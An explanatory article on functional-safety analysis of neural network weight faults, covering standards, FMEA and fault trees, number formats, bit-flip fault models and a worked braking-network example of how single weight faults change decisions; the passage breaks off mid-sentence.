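# Fault models for neural network weights, and what structural safety analysis can and cannot show

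## Faults, failures and the weights of a neural network

A fault model for neural network weights is a list of the ways the weights can go wrong, simple enough to use and precise enough to simulate. The weights are numbers set by training and stored in a memory chip, and together they determine what the network does with an input. A fault may raise or lower a stored weight, or turn it into something that is no longer a usable number. Engineers who build cars, medical devices and industrial plant routinely analyse hardware by considering how each part can fail, and some now apply this method to neural networks.

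The method belongs to functional safety, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. For example, a valve has to open when the pressure rises, and a brake has to act when a child steps into the road. There are other ways to deal with a hazard, and *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, gives first place to designs that remove it.

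### From a memory cell to a missed pedestrian

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or abnormal condition, an error is a wrong internal state that the fault causes, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible outside the component. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the relations between them, following work that a joint committee began in 1980.

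Suppose a car uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in its camera images, and a cosmic-ray particle passes through the memory chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1, which engineers call a bit flip. The bit is one of thirty-two that store a particular weight, so the weight now has the wrong value. This wrong value is the fault, and Avižienis and colleagues call it dormant while it has no effect. When the network processes the next camera frame, the processor multiplies by the wrong weight, and the resulting wrong sums inside the network are the error. These sums feed into later ones, and if enough of the disturbance reaches the output, the score for "pedestrian" drops below the score for "no pedestrian". The failure occurs when the network then reports an empty road.

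(On a strict reading of the 2004 definitions, the particle strike is the fault and the flipped bit is already an error, because stored information counts as part of a system's state. It is simpler with neural networks to start one link later and call the changed weight the fault.)

A component's failure is in turn a fault in the system that contains it, according to Part 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). The braking controller receives a false report that the road is empty, so it does not command braking and the car drives on. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on factors outside the electronics, such as whether a person is in the road and whether the driver can still stop.

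Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may never become a failure. The system may contain redundancy, by design or by accident (they remark that it is hard to build a system with none). Or the system may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or never use it at all. Much of the work on weight faults uses calculation and experiment to find out how much accidental redundancy a network with millions of weights contains.

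### Random faults and systematic faults

The particle strike is a random hardware fault, a physical event that affects one device at an unpredictable time. Wear and ageing cause other random hardware faults. People introduce systematic faults through the specification, design, data or process, and every copy of the product has them. The International Labour Organization (ILO) Encyclopaedia gives the example of a design mistake that makes a system fail on a particular combination of inputs.

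Random faults can be analysed statistically. Nobody can predict which chip a particle will hit, but a manufacturer can test many chips, count the failures and calculate a rate. The usual unit is the FIT ("failure in time"), defined in Ansys' software manual page *ISO 26262 Definitions* as one failure in 10⁹ hours. If a memory part has a rate of 100 FIT, and a million cars, each with one such part, run for 400 hours a year, the fleet accumulates 4 × 10⁸ hours and about 40 of the parts will fail each year. An engineer can compare that figure with a target, add a safeguard and recalculate.

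Such a calculation does not work for a systematic fault. A wrong line of code gives the wrong result every time the triggering input arrives, in every car, rather than wearing out. Developers who knew how often that would happen would know enough to fix it. Spare copies don't help much either. Two identical computers can survive a particle strike on one of them, but both will run the same wrong line, which is why Avižienis and colleagues call for separately designed channels to protect against reproducible design faults. Under the IEC's definition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can eliminate a systematic failure. The standards therefore control how people do the work, from writing requirements to testing, and require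 more rigour where more is at stake.

IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced 44% of the failures primarily to the specification and found that more than 60% were in the system before it entered service. The sample is small and comes from chemical plant and machinery, but a hardware failure rate would have predicted few of these incidents.

### IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

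IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and the parent of many industry standards. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) is the second edition of its first part; the original dates from 1998. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function has to cut risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a SIL 4 function by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. ISO 26262 adapts the scheme to road vehicles. Its levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most stringent, and depend on how severe the harm could be, how often people are in a situation where it could occur, and how well they can control the outcome. An ASIL is mainly a grade of development rigour, although ISO attaches numerical targets for random hardware failures to it. Salay, Queiroz and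 Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 development techniques in the software part of the standard. How strongly ISO recommends each one depends on the ASIL.

Both standards are being revised. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508's first part closed on 13 November 2026, and the scope of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) now includes a clarification on artificial intelligence. A draft released for comment by BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into classes. It covers software that existing methods can handle, and software that needs extra methods if developers meet the additional requirements of a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026) opened on 14 October 2026. The draft still excludes nominal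 performance from ISO 26262, so the standard does not cover a network that runs exactly as built but misses pedestrians because it learned badly.

### FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's parts and records how each one can fail, what would cause the failure, what would follow and what safeguard exists. ISO 26262 mandates analyses of this kind, as Salay and colleagues note. In a safety function that IEC uses as an illustration, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, or the vessel may rupture. An FMEA of this system could include these two rows for the pressure sensor.

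| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | Reads lower than the true pressure | Drift with age; blocked inlet | Valve stays shut at 2.6 bar; vessel may rupture | Second sensor, with an alarm if the two disagree |
| Pressure sensor | Reads higher than the true pressure | Drift with age; wiring fault | Valve opens without need; process stops | Same comparison; operator checks before restart |

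Many templates add a severity score, which No Magic, a maker of modelling software, bases on the most serious effect of the failure mode. The rupture would score high and the needless stop low, though the same drifting sensor could cause either.

An FMEA covers only the failure modes listed in its second column, and an analyst can easily leave one out. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which originated in the chemical industry, provides prompts for finding them. The analyst takes what an element should do and applies a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For the pressure reading, "less" and "more" give the two rows above. "No" gives a dead sensor and "other than" might give a reading from the wrong vessel, neither of which is in the table.

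Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis*, another software manual, describes a top-down method in which the analyst starts from one undesirable event, the top event, and works down through logic gates to its causes. For example, a vessel ruptures if the pressure rises AND the valve stays shut. The valve stays shut if the sensor reads low OR the controller fails OR the valve sticks. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together produce the top event and are all needed to do so; "pressure rises" with "sensor reads low" is one of three here. The analyst assigns probabilities to the basic events and combines them to estimate the probability of the top event. If the pressure has a 1 in 100 chance of rising in a year, and each of the three causes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present when it does, the chance of rupture is about 0.01 × 0.003,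 or 3 in 100,000 a year. That multiplication assumes independence, so it would be wrong if one power cut could both raise the pressure and disable the controller.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that the agency was discouraged by an early calculation, which gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and so relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

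### Neurons, layers and training

A neural network is a long calculation made of small, similar steps. Each step is a neuron. It takes some input numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds up the products together with one more stored number, the bias b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then applies an activation function to z. This is a fixed rule that bends the result, and without it the whole network would collapse into one large weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

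ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

With inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.8, and a bias of 0.1, z is 0.3 and the neuron outputs 0.3. If the second input changes to 2, z becomes −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0, as it does for every negative z.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, such as the pixels of an image. Each later layer takes the outputs of the one before, and the last produces the scores. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights, and the largest networks have many billions.

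Nobody picks these values by hand. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on examples, computes a number L, the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs are, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. After many such steps, the developers freeze the weights and ship them. Running the frozen network on new inputs is called inference, during which the processor reads the weights without rewriting them. A weight that is corrupted in service therefore stays wrong for every later image until someone reloads it, whereas a transient error in a single multiplication affects only the current image.

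### How a computer stores a weight

The standard 32-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign s, eight bits give an exponent e, and twenty-three bits give a fraction f, which is read as a whole number. For ordinary values, with e from 1 to 254, the weight is

w = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f / 2²³)

The weight −0.40625 looks like this in memory:

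| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 1 | 01111101 | 10100000000000000000000 |
| Meaning | negative | 125 − 127 = −2 | 1 + 0.625 = 1.625 |

The value is therefore −1 × 2⁻² × 1.625 = −0.40625. The exponent bits set the size of the number and the fraction bits set its fine detail, so some of the thirty-two bits matter much more than others. The format can represent numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, while trained weights are mostly small, often below 1 in magnitude. A stored exponent of 255 represents either infinity or "not a number", which marks the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0.

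To save memory and energy, developers often convert the weights to 8-bit integers before shipping. The integer q runs from −128 to 127, and a scale factor S, which a whole layer or part of one shares, turns it back into a weight:

w ≈ S × q

With S = 0.01, the weight −0.40625 becomes −40.625, which rounds to −41 and is stored as the bits 11010111. It reads back as −0.41. This rounding is deliberate, so −41 is now the correct value, and a fault is any departure from it. With this scale factor, eight bits can only represent weights from −1.28 to 1.27, which limits the error that a fault in a single integer can cause. The scale factor is not limited in this way because it is usually a floating-point number, and a change to it changes every weight that shares it.

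The weight now begins to look like an entry in an FMEA. It has a place in the system, a correct value and a physical memory that can go wrong, and the terms "more", "less" and "other than" all make sense when applied to it. Salay and colleagues offer some support for this approach. They argue that whatever goes wrong inside a trained component, the failure is the familiar one of an incorrect output for some input, and that existing failure analysis applies.

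Unlike a pressure sensor, however, a weight of −0.40625 has no specified function and no true value to check it against. It is correct only in the sense that training produced it, and according to the same paper, retraining on slightly different data can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily. An engineer can fill in the row for a valve by knowing what valves do. What, then, does an analyst learn by treating each weight as a part that can fail?

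## Defining the faults a weight can have

The analyst first needs a list of the ways a weight can fail. Clause 11.5.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety and AI that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged, is the closest thing to official instructions for writing one. It defines a fault model as "a simplifying abstraction of real effects likely to cause errors".

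The analyst starts with a description of the system and its elements, then uses a method such as the HAZOP guide words to help find each element's failure modes. The analyst applies the resulting fault model to every element, by simulation or by hand. The model deliberately leaves out a lot of physical detail. A cosmic ray, a worn memory cell and a dip in the supply voltage can all leave the same wrong number in memory, so the model needs only one entry for all three.

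Going through every element makes the analysis complete only at the fault model's level of abstraction. Suppose the model has six fault types and the network has 1,000 weights. A program that works through all 6,000 cases has covered everything in the model, but a fault in the memory's address lines could still make two weights swap places. The cases might include each of the two wrong values separately, but never both together, because each case changes only one weight. Working through the cases more carefully would not help, because the model does not include swaps.

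The clause also names four things that matter to a fault model for machine learning: the trained model; the data sets for training, validation and testing; the learning process; and the connection between the machine-learning and safety life cycles, for which it suggests an FMEA of the development process. If the training set has no examples of people in wheelchairs, training still gives every weight a value, and a fault model for weights does not include this omission.

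### From guide words to formulas

The clause does not apply the guide words to a weight. Applying them gives roughly three faults: the weight is too high ("more"), too low ("less"), or corrupt in some other way ("no", "reverse", "other than"). These descriptions are adequate for a discussion but too imprecise for a simulation. For example, −0.2 is higher than −0.41 on the number line but smaller in magnitude. Setting a weight to zero makes it too high if it was negative and too low if it was positive.

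The formulas define each fault unambiguously, with w as the value the developers shipped and w′ as the value the processor reads. The last column uses the weight −0.41, stored in memory as the 8-bit integer −41 with a scale factor of 0.01.

| Fault | Formula | Result for w = −0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of weight | w′ = 0 | 0 |
| Saturation | w′ = the largest or smallest value the format allows | 1.27 or −1.28 |
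| Sign reversal | w′ = −w | 0.41 |
| Drift towards zero | w′ = (1 − a)w, with a between 0 and 1 | about −0.33 for a = 0.2 |
| Additive deviation | w′ = w + δ | −0.31 for δ = 0.1 |
| Stuck-at bit | one bit always reads 0, or always reads 1 | 0.87 if the top bit always reads 0 |
| Bit flip | one bit changes to its opposite | 0.87 for the top bit, −0.42 for the lowest |

The bit faults depend on how the format weighs each bit. An 8-bit integer with bits b₇ to b₀ has the value

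q = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀

so a flip of bit k moves the weight up or down by S × 2ᵏ, where S is the scale factor. For −41 the bits are 11010111. A flip of the top bit removes the −128 and leaves 87, or 0.87 after scaling. A flip of the next bit removes 64 and gives −1.05.

The same kind of fault has a much wider range of results in the 32-bit floating-point format, where the weight is −0.40625. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by about 0.00000003, flipping the lowest exponent bit halves it, and flipping the top exponent bit turns it into about −1.4 × 10³⁸. No single flip can turn this weight into "not a number", because two of its exponent bits are 0 and both would have to become 1. Weights with a magnitude between 1 and 2 have only one 0 in the exponent, so one flip is enough.

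In floating point, a separate bit holds the sign, so a single flip reverses it. In the 8-bit integer format, −41 is 11010111 and 41 is 00101001, so reversing the sign takes seven flips. An analyst who copies "sign reversal" from a floating-point project to an integer one may therefore be modeling a fault that was likely in the first but hardly ever occurs in the second.

Each bit of an eight-bit weight can stick at zero or one, which gives sixteen possible single-bit faults. Eight of these leave the weight unchanged because the bit sticks at its correct value, and the other eight produce the same wrong values as the eight possible bit flips. Rewriting the correct weight repairs a flipped bit but not a stuck one. A stuck bit that is harmless now can also cause errors after a software update changes the weight. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, a paper from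 August 2026, describes permanent stuck-at faults, which fix weights at zero or one, as common in memristive hardware, where an electrical resistance stores the weight.

The additive formula has several versions. In *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (2019), an attacker changes one weight or bias by a fixed amount δ in either direction, so the analyst can calculate how large δ can be before the network's answer changes. For analogue hardware, where every stored value is slightly off, the analyst can instead draw a random δ for each weight from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In the interval version, δ may be anything from −ε to ε. *ModelStar*, by Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, uses reachability analysis to check a network's safety under weight perturbations. The software tool NNV includes this method, and its documentation, *Weight Perturbation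 Verification (ModelStar)*, specifies interval bounds on the weights of linear layers.

An interval covers infinitely many wrong values with one entry, but an analyst has to check which real faults fit inside it. With S = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the interval covers flips of the lowest four bits, which move the weight by 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 or 0.08. Flips of the upper four bits move it by 0.16 to 1.28, so a proof of safety for this interval would leave out half of all single bit flips.

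### Catalogues of weight faults since 1989

The choice of fault types can reverse a design decision. *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks* (Carter, Rudolph and Nucci, 1989) reports an experiment on a simple network used to control robot arms. For each input, a fixed rule called the address generator picks a small number C of weights, and the network outputs their sum. Neighbouring inputs share many weights, so what the network learns about one input carries over to those nearby. A larger C spreads this learning further, which is why the paper calls C the generalization parameter.

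Carter and colleagues trained the network without faults and then damaged it. A "loss of weight" fault set a weight to zero. A "saturated weight" fault set it to a large value, as might happen if the top bit stuck at 1. To do the most damage, they removed the largest weights first and saturated the smallest first, but never put two faults among the weights that a single input uses. They present results for a network with 250 weights. In the main test, it had learned one cycle of a sine wave, with C at 4, 8 or 16.

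As C rose, lost weights did less damage and saturated weights did more. To see why, suppose the output should be 1 and the weights contribute equally. With C = 4, each weight is 0.25, so losing one causes an error of 0.25 at four neighbouring inputs, and the squared errors add up to 0.25. With C = 16, each weight is about 0.06, so losing one causes an error of that size at sixteen inputs, and the squared errors add up to about 0.06. If a weight instead saturates at 1, the error with C = 4 is 0.75 at four inputs, and the squared errors add up to 2.25. With C = 16, the error is about 0.94 at sixteen inputs, and the squared errors add up to about 14.

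So an engineer whose fault model included only lost weights would have raised C and made the network more vulnerable to saturated weights. The benefit of a larger C against lost weights also depended on the task. When the network had learned a sudden step rather than a smooth wave, losing a large weight shifted the step or produced a second one, and a smaller C limited the damage. Carter and colleagues note that classification resembles this case, since a classifier's output also jumps at a boundary.

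Their study also shows that completeness depends on the level chosen, since testing every weight in the network could still miss the worst fault. They left out the address generator because they expected it to be difficult to study, but they warned that faults there might have the most severe effects.

Many researchers at the time assumed that neural networks are naturally fault tolerant, much as a brain survives the death of some of its cells. Bolt (1992) posed this as a question in the subtitle of a University of York doctoral thesis, *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks: are neural networks inherently fault tolerant?* In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, a report for the US Air Force, Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994) found that the failure of one neuron or connection could completely disable some well-known networks.

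The Air Force report gives a fuller list of faults. A weight can be lost, saturate at its maximum, drift towards zero, or change randomly by a percentage of its current value. These categories overlap, since a change of −100% is the same as loss. Four similar faults apply to a neuron's output. The list doesn't include bit flips, which only make sense for weights in a digital format. It treats a weight as a quantity on a connection, which suited the analogue chips of the period.

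Mehrotra and colleagues do not count noisy input data as a fault, and neither do Carter and colleagues, who call that usage inappropriate. However, *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) defines a fault as an input outside the specified set. A network that is "fault tolerant" in this sense handles unusual images but may still fail if one bit in its memory flips. Readers who see the term in a safety document should check which kind of fault was tested.

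Later catalogues covered more than weights. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility commissioned a guide to checking neural networks when no standard for it existed. The book, *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (2006), includes a chapter by Pullum and Taylor on risk and hazard analysis. Salay and colleagues cite catalogues of network faults from other work by Pullum and from work by Kurd, and divide such faults into two groups. Faults in the first group only look specific to neural networks. For example, if a neuron randomly changes its connections in service, the cause is an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the second group belong to machine learning itself and occur in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set.

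On this division, a flipped bit in a weight is an ordinary fault, since the same memory fault could corrupt any other stored data. Engineers can therefore use decades of experience with memory, but a fault model for weights covers the less novel part of what can go wrong. In a later encyclopedia article, *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Pullum judges that many techniques from the books of that period remain relevant but that deep learning has added unsolved problems.

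### An FMEA worksheet for one weight

An analyst can use the formulas to fill in a worksheet for the weight −0.41. If the weight multiplies an input x, a fault changes the neuron's sum by (w′ − w)x. The "local effect" column gives this change for x = 1.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Weight becomes | Local effect | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Memory word cleared | 0 | +0.41 | Checksum; reload from a good copy |
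| Saturated high | Fault in the circuit that reads the memory | 1.27 | +1.68 | Range check; second read path |
| Top bit flipped | Particle strike | 0.87 | +1.28 | Error-correcting memory |
| Lowest bit flipped | Particle strike | −0.42 | −0.01 | Error-correcting memory |
| Top bit stuck at 0 | Worn cell | 0.87 | +1.28 | Memory test; spare cell |
| Top bit stuck at 1 | Worn cell | −0.41 | None while this value is in the cell | Memory test that writes both 0 and 1 |

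The columns for the effect on the whole system and its severity, which a normal FMEA includes, are missing. An engineer who knows the plant can fill them in for a pressure sensor, but nobody can do so for a weight just by looking at it. If the neuron's sum was −5, adding 1.28 leaves it negative and the neuron still outputs 0, but if the sum was −1, the neuron switches on and disturbs the next layer. Both can happen within a second as the camera image changes. Only a calculation or an experiment can fill in the two columns, and the answer is a range of effects over many inputs instead of a single phrase.

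Then there is the number of rows. For a network with I inputs, H neurons in a middle layer and O outputs, Mehrotra and colleagues count

K = (I + 1)H + (H + 1)O

weights, including the biases. With three inputs, four middle neurons and two outputs this comes to 26. At six rows each the worksheet has 156 rows, which is tedious but possible.

A network with 21 million weights, a modest size for image recognition, needs 126 million rows. An analyst who completed one row a minute for 1,700 hours a year would need a little over 1,200 years. Listing each bit flip separately gives 168 million rows for 8-bit weights and 672 million for 32-bit weights. These counts assume one fault at a time. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ ways to flip two of the 168 million bits. Whether an analyst must consider pairs depends on how they arise. Mehrotra and colleagues mention a simple assumption, that faults occur independently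 at different places and times, and a more complex one, that several occur together.

Nobody writes such a worksheet by hand, and the TR 5469 clause mentions automated analysis. In practice, the six rows specify the changes that a program makes to every weight or to a sample of weights.

### Bits, weights, neurons and layers

The analyst can reduce the count by choosing larger elements. Take a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each and 8-bit weights.

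| Level | Elements in this layer | Typical fault | What the analyst loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 8 million | Bit 7 flips | Results that carry over to another number format |
| Weight | 1 million | Weight becomes 0 | The physical cause and its likelihood |
| Neuron | 1,000 | Output stuck at 0 | Which weight was wrong, and by how much |
| Layer | 1 | Wrong scale factor | Everything that happens inside the layer |

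Faults defined at the level of bits are close to the physical hardware. A manufacturer's failure rate for a memory chip converts fairly directly into a rate for each bit, so the analyst can work out how often a fault will occur as well as what it does. Analysts can also model faults at a lower level, in the logic gates that do the arithmetic, but this is rarely practical for a whole network. *FTT-NAS* (2020), which describes an automated search for fault-tolerant network designs, calls gate-level analysis very inefficient for this purpose. It instead uses statistical models of errors in weights and intermediate results. For a classifier, it counts a functional error only when the top-ranked class changes.

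*Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (Piuri, 2001) groups errors in a stored weight with errors in multiplying by that weight, because nobody can tell them apart without knowing how the hardware works. This is reasonable for a single input, since both errors give the same wrong product, but not over a whole drive, because only the error in the stored weight persists. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) therefore separates weight faults, which alter the network's parameters, from neuron faults, which alter its intermediate results during a computation.

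The analyst also has to decide what counts as one weight. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. With a 3 × 3 grid and 224 × 224 positions, the network uses each of the nine weights 50,176 times per image. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a fault corrupts the stored parameter rather than an individual connection. In its notation, connection e carries the weight θ_π(e), where π(e) identifies the stored parameter that the connection reads. If that parameter is wrong, every connection that reads it has the wrong weight.

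If an analyst drew the network as a diagram and made one connection faulty at a time, there would be 50,176 cases for each of these weights. A fault in the stored value can't cause any of them. It makes all 50,176 connections wrong at once, and the analysis would not include that case.

Modelling faults in neurons instead of weights leaves fewer cases to analyse. Piuri distinguishes four kinds of error: in an incoming signal, in a weight or its multiplication, in the sum, and in the activation function. Unless the activation function hides the error, each one makes the neuron's output wrong, and so gives the next layer a wrong input. A single fault model, a wrong neuron output, can therefore represent all four. But the standard neuron faults are severe. A neuron whose output is stuck at 0 has the same effect as losing all its outgoing weights, whereas a flipped low bit in one incoming weight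 might shift its output by one per cent. And if the neuron is critical, the analyst still does not know which of its 1,000 weights to protect.

Treating a whole layer as the unit of failure is too coarse for most purposes, but it suits faults with a common cause, such as a corrupted scale factor or the wrong weight file. Fault models that change one weight at a time never produce either fault.

Piuri recommends working at two levels. The designer first studies abstract errors, without reference to any chip, to see which ones the network masks without added protection. The designer then maps the physical faults of the chosen hardware, with their probabilities, onto those abstract errors and adds protection where an error is both frequent and harmful. This mapping is necessary because errors in digital hardware are not generally small, although Piuri observes that much earlier work on fault-tolerant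 networks assumed they were. For example, a fault in the top bit of an 8-bit weight can cause a large error.

### Too high compared with what?

All the formulas above compare the weight with the value the developers shipped. This baseline is convenient because a weight can be checked against a stored copy without understanding what the weight does.

Developers may round the weights before shipping, so this baseline could be either the original or the rounded weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* and NNV both list rounding after training as a source of weight deviation. Rounding −0.40625 to −0.41 gives a δ of −0.00375. This is not a fault if the developers tested the 8-bit network. If they tested the 32-bit network but shipped the 8-bit one, almost every shipped weight differs from the one they tested, and they need to show that the differences don't matter.

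The other possible baseline is the value that safe behaviour would need. People often mean this when they say a weight is "too high", but it is much harder to define. Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function, so their standard applies to the network's outputs, not its weights. Even for outputs, there may be no such standard. Pullum's article cites a survey in which engineers said it is difficult or impossible to define the right output for each input.

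Even if the right outputs are known, a weight has no single right value. For example, a ReLU neuron might have weights 0.5 and −0.8 and a bias of 0.1, and the next layer might multiply its output by 2. Doubling both weights and the bias, and halving the multiplier to 1, gives the same result for every input. The first weight is 0.5 in the original network and 1.0 in the rescaled one, so neither value can be too high or too low by itself.

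The question of what value a weight should have makes more sense if all the other weights stay fixed. A very simple detector might multiply one image feature x by one weight w and report a pedestrian if the result is above 0.5. Suppose training produced w = 0.6. A pedestrian in dim light gives x = 0.7, so the score is 0.42 and the detector misses the person. The weight still has its trained value, so there is no weight fault, but w would have to be above 0.714 for the detector to report this pedestrian. If the detector also has to ignore a road sign with x = 0.65, w can be at most 0.769.

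The detector is therefore safe on these two images only if the weight is between 0.714 and 0.769. A fault that raised the weight from 0.6 to 0.75 would make the detector right about both, but the corrupted weight would still fail a checksum. If the road sign were replaced with one that gives x = 0.75, the weight could be at most 0.667 for the detector to ignore it, which is too low to detect the pedestrian. No value of this weight would then be safe for both images, so the developers would have to change something else.

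## Calculating how one faulty weight changes the output

The FMEA worksheet for a single weight still lacks the fault's effect on the whole system and the severity of that effect. For a network with eight weights, an engineer can work out the effect by hand from a few quantities. The same quantities determine the effect in a network with millions of weights.

### A braking network with eight weights

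Suppose a car decides whether to brake from two numbers. The input x₁ measures how fast the gap to an object ahead is closing, and is negative if the gap is growing. The input x₂ measures how large the object looks. Two hidden neurons, so called because they sit between the inputs and the outputs, feed two scores:

h₁ = ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.75x₂)

brake = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂

continue = −0.2h₁ + 0.9h₂

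The car takes the action with the higher score. At x = (1, 2), both hidden neurons output 1, and the scores are 1.4 for braking and 0.7 for continuing, so the car brakes. The difference between the two scores, here 0.7, is the decision margin. At x = (−1, 2), where the distance to the object is growing, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2. The scores are then 1.2 for braking and 1.8 for continuing, so the car continues.

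Here are four faults, one at a time, at x = (1, 2):

| Fault | Weight becomes | Brake | Continue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.6 lost | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Brake |
| Weight 0.8 lost | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Continue |
| Top exponent bit of 0.9 flips (32-bit format) | 3.06 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 | 3.06 × 10³⁸ | Continue |
| Top bit of 0.8 flips (8-bit format, scale 0.01) | −0.48 | 0.12 | 0.7 | Continue |

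The network masks the loss of the weight 0.6. The error reaches the brake score and reduces the margin by six-sevenths, but the car still brakes, so there is no failure.

The 32-bit format stores 0.9 as 1.8 × 2⁻¹, with 126 in the exponent field. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to that field, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ and gives 3.06 × 10³⁸. The 8-bit format stores 0.8 as the integer 80. Flipping its top bit subtracts 128 and leaves −48, which represents −0.48. A range check would catch the first fault but not the second, because −0.48 is a legal value and close to the −0.5 elsewhere in the network. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) opens with the same kind of fault, in which a stored 85 becomes −43.

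### How much error a weight can tolerate

Take a weight w that connects a hidden neuron with output h to one of the two scores, and suppose a fault changes it to w + δ. That score changes by δh and the other score stays the same. If the change is harmful, meaning that it lowers the winning score or raises the losing one, the decision survives as long as the change is smaller than the margin m:

|δ| × h < m, or |δ| < m / h

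This is the tolerance condition for a weight in the output layer. At x = (1, 2), it allows a harmful change of up to 0.7 in any one of the four output weights. Losing the weight 0.6 is within that limit, but losing the weight 0.8 exceeds it. A change in the harmless direction can be any size. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* derives the same condition for networks with many outputs. To change the result, a fault that raises a wrong score has to close the gap between that score and the highest score, while a fault that lowers the highest score only has to bring it below the second-highest.

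Both m and h depend on the input, so a weight has no fixed tolerance. At x = (2, 1) the second hidden neuron is off, the scores are 1.0 and −0.25, and the margin is 1.25. At x = (1, 3) the hidden neurons output 1.25 and 1.75, and the margin is 0.725.

| Fault | x = (1, 2) | x = (2, 1) | x = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 becomes 0 | Masked | Masked | Car continues |
| 0.8 becomes 0 | Car continues | Masked | Car continues |
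| 0.9 becomes 3.06 × 10³⁸ | Car continues | Masked | Car continues |
| 0.8 becomes −0.48 | Car continues | Car continues | Car continues |

At x = (2, 1) the network masks even the error of 3.06 × 10³⁸, because it multiplies that weight by zero. At x = (1, 3) it no longer masks the loss of 0.6. The margin is slightly larger than at (1, 2), but h₂ has also grown, which reduces the tolerance to 0.725 / 1.75, or about 0.41.

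For a network this small, the engineer can describe a fault's effect over all inputs and write it in the effect column. When both hidden neurons are on, the healthy network's margin is 0.65x₁ + 0.025x₂, and losing the 0.6 weight changes it to 0.95x₁ − 0.425x₂. When the gap is closing, the faulty car therefore fails to brake whenever x₂ is more than about 2.24 times x₁, which happens with objects that look large but are approaching slowly.

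In the MIT thesis *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Dzwonczyk (1991) used geometry to calculate the probability that weight faults cause errors. The neurons in the thesis output only +1 or −1, and each neuron's weights define a boundary between two classes of input. A weight fault tilts this boundary, and the neuron misclassifies the inputs that lie between the old and new positions. Receiving −1 instead of +1 affects the next layer in the same way as reversing the sign of the weight that multiplies it, so Dzwonczyk could treat errors from one layer as weight faults in the next. This step only works because each neuron has just two possible outputs.

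The size of the activation h also affects how much a weight fault matters in large networks. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) traced catastrophic bit flips in OPT-125M, a small language model, to weights that multiply one internal signal. That signal reaches a magnitude of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. For the same margin, the allowable error in a weight on that signal is about one-thirtieth of that for a weight on a neighbouring signal. An engineer who looked only at the stored weights would see nothing unusual about the more sensitive one.

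### Faults in hidden layers

A fault in a hidden layer affects both scores. Suppose a fault adds δ to a weight between input xᵢ and a hidden neuron. The neuron's sum changes by δxᵢ, and if the neuron is on and stays on, its output changes by the same amount. The margin then changes by δxᵢ(a − b), where a is the weight from this neuron to the winning score and b is its weight to the other one. A harmful change is tolerable if

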